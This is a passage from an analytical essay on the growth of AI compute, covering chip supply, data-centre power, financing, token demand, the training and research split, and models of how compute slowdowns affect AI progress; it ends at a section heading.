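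The assumption about longer runs also looks safe, since three times Llama's 72 days is about seven months, and longer runs make little sense only after nine. But Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips and power faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

Training compute is harder to check because developers often keep it secret. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 2030 figure is 400 times as large. Growth of 4× a year would close that gap in 4.3 years, so the trend was on schedule in 2025.

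For electricity, the study assumed that American data centers would grow about 15% a year. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts an increase from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, or 46% a year. That is about three times the rate the study assumed, but it depends on whether the grid can deliver the power.

### Why longer lead times could slow growth

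A constant lead time doesn't slow growth. If every data center takes three years to build, a company that starts a larger one each year will also open a larger one each year. Growth slows if lead times keep getting longer, or if investors want to see the results of one project before they pay for the next. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that both would happen.

Investors have good reason to wait. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data center needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousand times as much computing power would cost roughly $10 trillion, and nobody knows whether it would be profitable. An investor who scales up tenfold at a time can stop after the first step, having spent about 1% of the full price. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

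The table lists Epoch AI's lead times. The last column is a simple calculation for the extreme case where investors wait the full lead time of L years before committing to a step ten times as large. Growth then can't exceed a factor of 10^(1/L) a year.

| What the developer has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time | Fastest growth with full waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 | No limit |
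| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months | 100× |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | 3.2× to 10× |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | 2.2× to 3.2× |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | 3.2× |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | 1.6× to 1.8× |

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the stock was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase would add about a year to lead times, and that this would push the date to around 2035. One extra year per tenfold increase explains only about two of the five years of delay. The rest comes from delays accumulating from one round of investment to the next. Reaching $1 trillion in 2035 would mean growth of about 1.5× a year, or a little over half the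 old slope on a logarithmic chart.

Epoch AI also gave reasons for doubt. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for a crash program. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although a project of that size usually takes one or two years. A few months later, Epoch AI (2025) reported that even gigawatt-scale data centers can be built in two years or less.

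So far investors have not waited long to fund more AI capacity. Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI finds that spending on compute is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. One reason may be that investors can see revenue rising from chips already running, before the next data center opens. But the slowest step, a wave of new chip factories built for AI, is still mostly ahead, so the hardest test of whether investors will wait is yet to come.

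### Power for the largest training runs

In August 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, forecast how much power the largest runs would need. The method in EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) is a division:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

Compute grows 4.2× a year, efficiency 1.33× to 1.52×, and the length of runs 1.1× to 1.2×. Dividing compute growth by the midpoints of the other two ranges gives power growth of about 2.6× a year. The largest runs used 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. EPRI thought the upper end less likely because the forecast leaves out supply limits.

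The largest data centers have kept up with this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3× a year, while the record for computing power has grown 3.3× a year. Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and nothing much larger to open until the second half of 2027. By then the record would be less than a third of the trend value. Two sites with about 3.5 million and 3.7 million H100-equivalents would bring it back near the trend around the end of 2027. Even if both open on time, the record will have grown only 2.2× a year since Colossus 2. A forecaster who looked at the data in mid-2027 could easily mistake the gap between openings for a limit on growth.

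A training run can also use several sites, each drawing on a different part of the grid. The chips must synchronize the model's weights after every batch of text, so distance slows training. A 2024 Epoch AI study considered data centers on an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run could make about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, that would allow 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, far more than the power supply could support. The amount of data to exchange is a tighter limit. A model with 16 trillion weights would need about five seconds per update over a single modern network switch, which would cap the run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using many switches, and the faster ones expected by 2030, would raise the cap to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

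Google has already split the training of Gemini models across several metropolitan areas. Companies still prefer one very large site, perhaps because good sites haven't run out. Splitting a training run helps when the local grid connection is the limit, but it doesn't increase the country's total power supply.

### The grid and its other users

Power plants are so cheap compared with chips that developers would gladly pay for them. An H100 costs around $17,000 per kilowatt of power it needs, while a gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. Epoch AI estimated that paying for the plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to 40% by 2030.

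Delays are harder to shorten by spending more. A gas or solar plant can take less than two years to build, but the average wait to connect a new plant to the American grid had reached five years by 2024. A large transformer could take two years to arrive, and a transmission line takes about ten years to build. If the power needed for the largest training run grows 2.2× a year, it would grow about 2,700-fold in that decade, so no utility could sensibly plan a line around that trend.

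*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) cites an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, which found that power to data centers has grown 19% a year since 2000, while the capacity of the American grid has grown 2% a year. Data centers used about 5% of that capacity in 2025. Howden estimates that to keep to that share through 2030, they would have to get as much as 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid. Howden thinks this is unlikely. But 110 GW over five years is 22 GW a year, and the United States added an average of 25 GW of gas plants a year between 2000 and 2010. That precedent makes the figure more plausible, although new plants would also need pipelines.

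Some companies have started securing their own power. xAI ran gas generators at Colossus while it waited for more grid power, and Google bought the energy company Intersect Power, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Some states now require data centers to bring their own power supply. Martucci adds in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026) that developers are becoming more flexible about when they use power.

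Delays are common and seem to be getting worse. Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time. The historical figure for projects due within a year was about 72%, according to the American Public Power Association, which lists labor and equipment shortages as the most common causes of delay. Tom's Hardware describes satellite images that suggest possible delays at 40% of AI construction sites, though the companies deny falling behind. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that about a quarter of projects were late in 2025, yet the capacity added that year was still a record. If every project opened a year late, capacity would follow the same growth line a year behind. The drop from 72% is more worrying because it suggests that lead times are getting longer.

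Other electricity users are already helping to pay for the expansion. Arshad describes a study in which Cornell researchers estimated that data centers raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas. In the four grids they studied, data centers paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused. A fast-growing use can keep up its pace this way for as long as other users accept the higher costs.

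Local opposition can delay a data center that has chips, money and a grid connection, and the 2024 study barely considered it. On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risk after the elections. That is nearly three times the total demand Goldman Sachs expects in 2027, so much of it probably would not have opened soon anyway. Developers often apply in several regions and build only at the best site, so lists of planned projects are a poor guide to supply.

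### Who pays for the expansion

Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has already overtaken the cash their businesses bring in. Epoch AI forecast that this would happen in the third quarter of 2026, because spending was growing about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending began to exceed cash flow in the second quarter. The forecast was within one quarter of the reported date partly because it covered a short period and the two growth rates were far apart.

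Capital spending continued past the crossing because these companies are profitable and can borrow. But if both trends continue, they would need to borrow rapidly growing amounts, with outside money covering 28% of capital spending one year after the crossing and 48% after two.

Anthropic is a good test of whether lenders will provide the money, since it had much less cash than the cloud companies. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of which lenders agreed to before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

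About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data center projects, with Google guaranteeing some of the rent.

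Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. This seems right for 2026, and the $4.5 billion shows that some lenders will take the risk on Anthropic directly. The arrangement may be harder to repeat at larger scale. Its backers want it to support more than 20 GW by 2028, which at a similar price per gigawatt would mean up to about $700 billion of debt. Someone would have to guarantee much of that, and the natural guarantors are suppliers whose income depends on AI. If demand for AI fell sharply, the customer's payments, the resale value of the chips and the guarantor's profits would all fall.

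The Bank of England raised a similar concern on November 26, when it warned about the scale of AI financing in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Bank expects the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is over twice as much as last year and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. If the cloud companies doubled their bond issuance three more times while other companies' issuance stayed constant, their share would reach 41%. The Bank estimates their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

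The Information goes further and describes capital as already the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that data centers could need 156 GW by 2030. It puts the total investment required at nearly $7 trillion. These figures show how much money the trend would need, but they aren't evidence that lenders are refusing to provide it, which would show up as canceled deals and rising interest rates.

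Finance can change faster than power supply or factory capacity. Lenders can commit billions in weeks and lose confidence just as fast. Projects that are already funded would mostly continue, so a credit freeze in 2027 might not slow the growth of compute much until 2028 or later.

### A constraint or the end of a surge

Growth in newly sold computing power slowed from about 6× in 2023 to about 2.5× a year since 2024. This could mean that supply had reached a limit, or only that 2023 was an unusual year.

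Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's H100, then a new chip, led the surge of 2023. Growth that fast was possible because AI was still a small customer and suppliers could switch existing capacity to it. For example, Epoch AI noted in a 2024 study that much of the growth in high-bandwidth memory came from production lines that had been making ordinary memory. Suppliers can make that switch quickly, but only once per line.

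Since then, supply has probably limited growth. Packaging and then memory ran short, and TSMC's customers kept asking for more than it could make, whereas weaker demand would have made chips cheaper and easier to get. On this reading, the surge ended when the easily converted capacity ran out, and 2.5× a year is roughly what the industry can manage by building new capacity and improving its chips. The constraint is therefore real, even though 2023 was an unusual year.

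The possible further slowdown since 2024 is weak evidence of a tighter limit, because buyers wait for new chips and suppliers ship them in bursts. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled in the next quarter.

Sales figures would also not show a power shortage at first, because a chip counts as sold even if it is in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI assumes a three-month gap between sale and use. If the gap grew to a year while the stock of chips grew 2.5× a year, the computing power in use would be about half of what the three-month assumption implies.

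## What happens when uses of AI compute outgrow the supply?

The supply of AI chips limits the total amount of computing, but one user's computing, or one kind of training inside a company, can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. As with Price's scientists and the population, the faster-growing part must eventually slow to the pace of the total, unless the total speeds up.

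### The largest developers' share

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for xAI. These five total 6.1 million, which is 38% of the 16 million in operation if chips are in use three months after their sale, or 51% of 12 million if the delay is six months.

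The other chips ran the recommendation systems behind social media feeds, smaller companies' language models, and models for images, biology and robots. The leading developers could therefore increase their computing power faster than the chip supply grew. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly 4× a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025.

In May 2026 Epoch AI worked out what happens when some developers' compute grows faster than the total. Suppose two developers have 20% of the world's AI compute, and theirs grows 4× a year while the total grows 3×. Their share doubles after ln 2 / ln(4/3), or 2.4 years, reaches 80% after 4.8 years, and reaches 100% after 5.6 (see the earlier table of crossing times). If all five developers grew this fast from 38%, they would reach 100% in 3.3 years. The practical ceiling is lower than 100%, but this makes only a moderate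 difference. With a ceiling of 67%, the two developers would reach the limit 1.4 years sooner.

AI used up room like this in the 2023 surge, when suppliers switched existing capacity to it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* notes that before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Developers are now taking over AI chips that other companies use, sometimes including each other's. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This raises Anthropic's share of the world total without changing the combined share of the five.

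Once the share stops rising, the developers' compute can keep growing 4× a year only if the world's total does too. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to grow 3.1× a year (4/1.3). From a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI suggests, spending would reach $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, close to the present GDP of the United States. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy. Otherwise the developers' compute has to grow more slowly. A drop from 4× to 2.5× a year, the recent growth factor for newly sold chips, would reduce the slope on a logarithmic chart to 0.66 of its old value, which counts as a compromise.

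Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to hit a "wall" at that point, because the stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, so two-thirds of it is new. If companies then keep spending the same amount each year, and each dollar buys 30% more compute than the year before, the stock grows 1.9× in the first year, 1.6× in the second and 1.5× in the third, with the growth factor approaching 1.3. This calculation ignores chips that wear out. Developers could also keep training new models and testing ideas with the chips they had.

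### Spending in 2026

The most recent figures show no sign that the largest developers have reached a limit on expanding their compute. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. With chips improving by 30% a year, fourfold annual growth in spending would normally mean about fivefold growth in compute. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year, which would mean about fourfold growth in compute.

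Anthropic's spending has probably grown faster than its compute recently, though. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's bill, on short-term contracts, and told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over the next two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly over 20 years, this would be about $45 billion a year, only a little more than Anthropic spends now. The payments are unlikely to be even, but the total is weaker evidence of future growth than it looks.

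Revenue pays for much of this compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Revenue also has a limit. If it tripled every year, it would match the size of the world economy in about six years, so either its growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

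Growth already shows signs of slowing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion that quarter. That was 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown by more than 140%. Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.6× a year. But Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argues from monthly estimates that revenue barely grew between July and September. This is consistent with You and Bye's figure of $65 billion for Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of July, since revenue for the whole third quarter is equivalent to $68 billion a year.

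Compute and infrastructure took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*. That spending grew nearly 80% in the quarter, while revenue grew 47%. If both rates held, it would exceed revenue in less than three quarters. Anthropic's compute spending can't outgrow its revenue for long, but the company can spend investors' money for a while, and it can avoid the shortfall by replacing its short-term contracts with cheaper ones.

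### Demand for tokens

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4× a year, while demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year. It concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near.

Epoch AI estimated supply as the number of tokens per second that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate at the end of 2025 if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6. It based its demand estimate on companies whose employees use AI heavily. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. About 14 million software engineers use AI daily. If they all used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

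Dividing capacity by demand gives the slack, which the crossing formula converts to years. The table uses Epoch AI's growth factors of 10 and 3.4.

| Length of each prompt, in tokens | Capacity, output tokens per second | Years to crossing, high demand | Years to crossing, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | Already past | 0.8 |

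The high estimate of demand is 20 times the low one, which moves each date by 2.8 years. The high estimate is probably too high for engineers, because Apple's $300 is a limit rather than typical spending, but engineers are only some of AI's users. The capacity figures omit Nvidia's older chips and all of its competitors' chips, which together supply about 60% of the world's AI compute. That omission roughly cancels a second error, which is that the figures count all the included chips as serving customers, although OpenAI uses about half its compute for research and training.

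The growth factor of 10 is less certain than it looks. It comes from the number of tokens that Google processes and from an estimate for all providers by the research firm Exponential View, and both probably count prompts as well as answers. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long conversations with AI agents now dominate the traffic. Its benchmark for coding agents reuses cached results for more than 95% of the prompt text. If an agent sends a prompt of 25,000 tokens and gets back 1,000, the count rises by 26,000, but with 95% of the prompt cached, the chips have only about 1,250 new prompt tokens to process. Token counts can therefore rise much faster than the computing work. Nobody outside the companies knows how the mix of small and large models has changed. Falling prices have also encouraged people to use more tokens.

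A more basic problem is that these figures count tokens served. A company can't serve more tokens than it can produce, so if tokens served grew 10× in a year, the supply of tokens did too. The capacity to serve a fixed model grew only 3.4×. The remaining factor of 2.9 must have come from smaller models, reuse of earlier work, busier chips and similar savings. Demand at a fixed price and model size may well have grown faster than capacity, as Epoch AI believes, but token counts can't show by how much.

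The supply estimate has also changed. If the 4.6× growth in capacity for running agents that Li reported in November lasted, each crossing time in the table would be about 40% longer.

### Prices, quotas and cheaper models

Prices and rationing are better evidence of a shortage, and both indicated one in the first half of 2026. Hourly chip rental prices rose about 30%. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry could not buy enough compute to meet full demand, even with capital spending near $700 billion a year. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Its expensive short-term contracts suggest that compute at short notice was still scarce in the third quarter.

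The evidence since then is mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), in the last full week of November the price of a B200 rose to $9.52 an hour while that of the newer B300 fell to $10.85. The B300's premium over the B200 dropped from 27% to 14% in that week. Because the two prices moved so much in opposite directions, a single week is a poor guide to the balance of supply and demand. Unsold servers are stronger evidence against a general shortage, though some may have the wrong chips or be in the wrong place.

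Slower revenue growth is ambiguous for the same reason. A company's sales growth can slow because customers want less compute or because the company has no more to sell. Rising rental prices would suggest a lack of compute, while falling prices would suggest weaker demand. With both happening in the same autumn, a forecaster shouldn't be confident in either explanation.

Customers can also use cheaper models. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, 7.5 times less than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and scores about as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best models did eight months earlier. Epoch AI guesses that about half of GPT-5.5's price is profit and that Kimi's price barely covers its costs. If so, Kimi is about 3.75 times cheaper to run. If every GPT-5.5 user switched to Kimi, this would offset about 15 months of growth in a gap that widens 2.9× a year.

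Users can repeat this switch as small models keep catching up. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. Stewart also cites an estimate that the world could soon run up to nearly 2 billion AI agents if they use cheap models.

The compute shortage in early 2026 led to higher prices and lower quotas for people who needed the largest models, but the total number of tokens kept growing. By the definitions used for the historical cases, this looks like a compromise, although a year of mixed evidence is too little to judge.

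### Research, training and customers

Every developer also has to divide its own compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and training on one side and customers on the other, after giving research and training a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models, a split of 60 to 40. (These figures come from press reports of Anthropic's projections.)

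Most of the compute for research and training goes to experiments, the many smaller runs on which developers try out designs, data and training methods before they commit to a final run. Epoch AI found this pattern at OpenAI in 2024, and the March 2026 *Epoch Brief* reports that final runs account for less than 30% of spending on research and training compute at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same is true of OpenAI today, its final training runs use less than 15% of its total compute.

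The largest training runs can therefore grow faster than the supply of compute for a while. A company that raised the share of its compute spent on final training runs from 15% to 60% could quadruple those runs without new chips, which is one year of growth at the usual 4× a year. But it would have to give up experiments, which improve the next model's design, or turn away customers, who bring in revenue. It also can't move all the compute that serves its customers to training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon sells access to a developer's model, the developer may have no control over the chips and so can't use them for research. Counting these chips would add about 25% to OpenAI's total compute.

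So far, growth in total compute has mattered much more than changes in how it is split. If research and training had 60% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 50% in 2025, their compute still grew 3.3× because the total quadrupled. In a year when the total grew only 1.3×, the same change in the split would give them just 8% more compute.

### Reinforcement learning and the training budget

Until 2024, developers used nearly all their training compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The compute used for reinforcement learning then grew extremely fast from a small base. OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 with about 10 times as much reinforcement learning compute as o1, which it had released four months earlier. Three such increases in a year would multiply that compute by 1,000.

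A use that takes a small share of training compute can grow quickly without raising the total much. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of training compute, a hundredfold increase only about doubles the total. If it already takes half, the same increase multiplies the total by about 50. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* therefore argued in 2025 that growth in reinforcement learning compute would have to slow, perhaps within a year, to the growth rate of total training compute, about 4× a year.

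OpenAI hasn't published the amounts, but a rough calculation is possible. DeepSeek's R1, which scored about as well as o1, used some 6 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning. If o1 used the same, o3 used 6 × 10²⁴, while the largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of about 17, and reinforcement learning would close it in

t = ln 17 / ln(1,000/4) = 0.5 years

If o3 really used a hundred times less, the answer is 1.3 years, only ten months later.

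In OpenAI's published curves, the score on a mathematics test rose by a roughly equal amount for each tenfold increase in training compute. When reinforcement learning compute grew 1,000× a year, it increased tenfold three times a year. At 4× a year, it would go through only 0.6 tenfold increases a year. This suggests that, all else being equal, gains from scaling reinforcement learning would come about a fifth as fast.

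Epoch AI cautioned that developers might run out of suitable hard problems before they ran out of compute, or find that the necessary experiments cost far more than the final training. It also said that improvement could continue after compute growth slowed if most of it had come from better data and algorithms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January 2025 that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working quickly to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions.

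### The slowdown that was due in 2026

Early in 2026, some forecasters applied this argument to METR's time horizons, which had doubled about every seven months over the longer record but roughly every three and a half months in the newer data. The forecasters attributed much of the speedup to reinforcement learning and expected it to end once this training took up a sizable part of companies' compute. They predicted that growth would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doubling in 2027.

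They expected to keep the gains already made. Two years of the faster doubling would leave time horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend, a gain equal to about two years' progress at the old pace. Others put the lasting gain at less than a year. The forecast also allowed for the possibility that AI would become useful enough in research to keep progress fast.

The results so far suggest that progress is speeding up rather than slowing to its old pace. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about 152 in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. GPT-5.5 reached 160 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The best score therefore rose at about 12 points a year between August and April, and about 24 points a year between April and November. A return to the old pace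 would have brought the rate down toward the 6 points a year seen before reasoning models. Epoch AI occasionally adds new tests to the index, so small differences between dates mean little, but the difference between these rates is large.

This is only a partial test of the forecast, which was about time horizons. METR measures those mainly on software tasks, while the index combines many kinds of test. At a stricter success rate of 80%, some people thought they saw growth in time horizons return to its old slope soon after o3. The forecast also has all of 2027 left to run.

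Still, the part of the forecast that covered 2026 looks wrong. Its arithmetic is sound, since reinforcement learning compute can't outgrow the training budget for long, whatever happens to test scores. The weak assumption was that nothing else would speed up when reinforcement learning slowed. OpenAI's base models, for instance, have improved faster since early 2026, which is a gain in pretraining.

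Another use of compute is now growing even faster than reinforcement learning did. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about once a month, or growing about 4,000× a year. At that rate, even if the agents started at only 0.1% of OpenAI's compute and the total kept growing 4× a year, they would require all of it within a year.

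## Does a slower input delay advanced AI?

A slowdown in compute will delay later advances if AI research depends mainly on compute. But if AI agents can do most of the research, progress could stay fast even when chips, power or money grow more slowly. Disagreement about how much research depends on compute explains much of the spread in current forecasts for highly capable AI, which run from 2027 to well into the 2030s.

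### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the most explicit case for a long delay. Their model predicts METR's time horizon from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the gain from algorithms, and F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. Algorithms improve because developers run experiments, so the model adds

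dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. The equation comes from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones, the economist of the weak links.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. The rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. If algorithms get ahead, ideas become harder to find faster than extra experiments can make up for, and progress slows until the two match again. With g for a growth rate (the logarithm of the yearly growth factor), they match when

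g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Whitfill and colleagues think this adjustment takes only months, because compute is growing so fast. They also assume that training and experiments keep roughly constant shares of a developer's research compute, so both grow at the same rate g. The time horizon then grows at the rate

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If γ, λ and β are constants, halving g also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

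The argument that γ is constant is based on historical growth rates. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate. If both rates were constant, γ must have been constant too.

The paper puts γ at about 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so time horizons should grow 0.89 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows 4× a year, time horizons would double every 6.8 months, close to the observed seven. If compute grows 2× a year, they would double every 14 months, or just under.

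### The test on Llama and Qwen

Algorithms and compute improved together, so the historical trend can't show the effect of compute alone. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but hardly at all in algorithms. If γ is constant, a logarithmic chart of time horizon against training compute should show straight lines with the same slope for both families.

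After each combination of model family and benchmark got its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation among 30 data points. The largest models fell slightly below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per weight. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it includes only two families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. A version in which γ falls as compute rises fits slightly better, at 97%. If γ does fall, a compute slowdown would be more harmful, because each further gain in time horizon would need a larger increase in compute than the last.

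Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information. Under those projections, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI would reach a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029, on tasks that take a person a month. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the old trend implies. A 50% success rate on one-week tasks would come only two years late, or seven if γ falls as the better-fitting version suggests.

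### The missing researchers

The equation for algorithms includes experiments as an input, but not researchers. This assumption rules out what the paper calls a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, and progress speeds up without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such a process begins.

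An appendix adds human researchers as an input to research, which barely changes the result. It gives labor a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, and OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

But the same formula gives a different answer if AI agents count as researchers. If compute growth falls from 4× to 2× a year, research labor growing 6.7× a year instead of 1.6× would fully offset the loss. No company could hire people that fast, but the number of AI agents it uses can easily grow faster.

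In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when this feedback would sustain itself. They consider how a 1% improvement in algorithms changes the rate of new discoveries if staff and compute stay fixed. Earlier discoveries affect later ones directly, usually by using up the easy ideas. They also affect them indirectly, by making AI more capable of finding further improvements. Progress accelerates without more staff or compute if the two effects together raise the rate of discovery by more than 1%, and gradually fades if they raise it by less.

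For example, suppose that a 1% gain in algorithms raises the discovery rate by 0.5% directly. It also makes AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.5% to the discovery rate. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the acceleration dies out. If each 1% of capability added 0.7% instead, the total would be 1.06 and the acceleration would continue. (These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in how useful AI is for research can change the outcome completely.)

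Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) estimated from real data that the acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain at 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and warned that it seemed to be rising. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would multiply productivity by 3.3 each year, and a 15% gain would multiply it by about 7.

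### Experiments need chips

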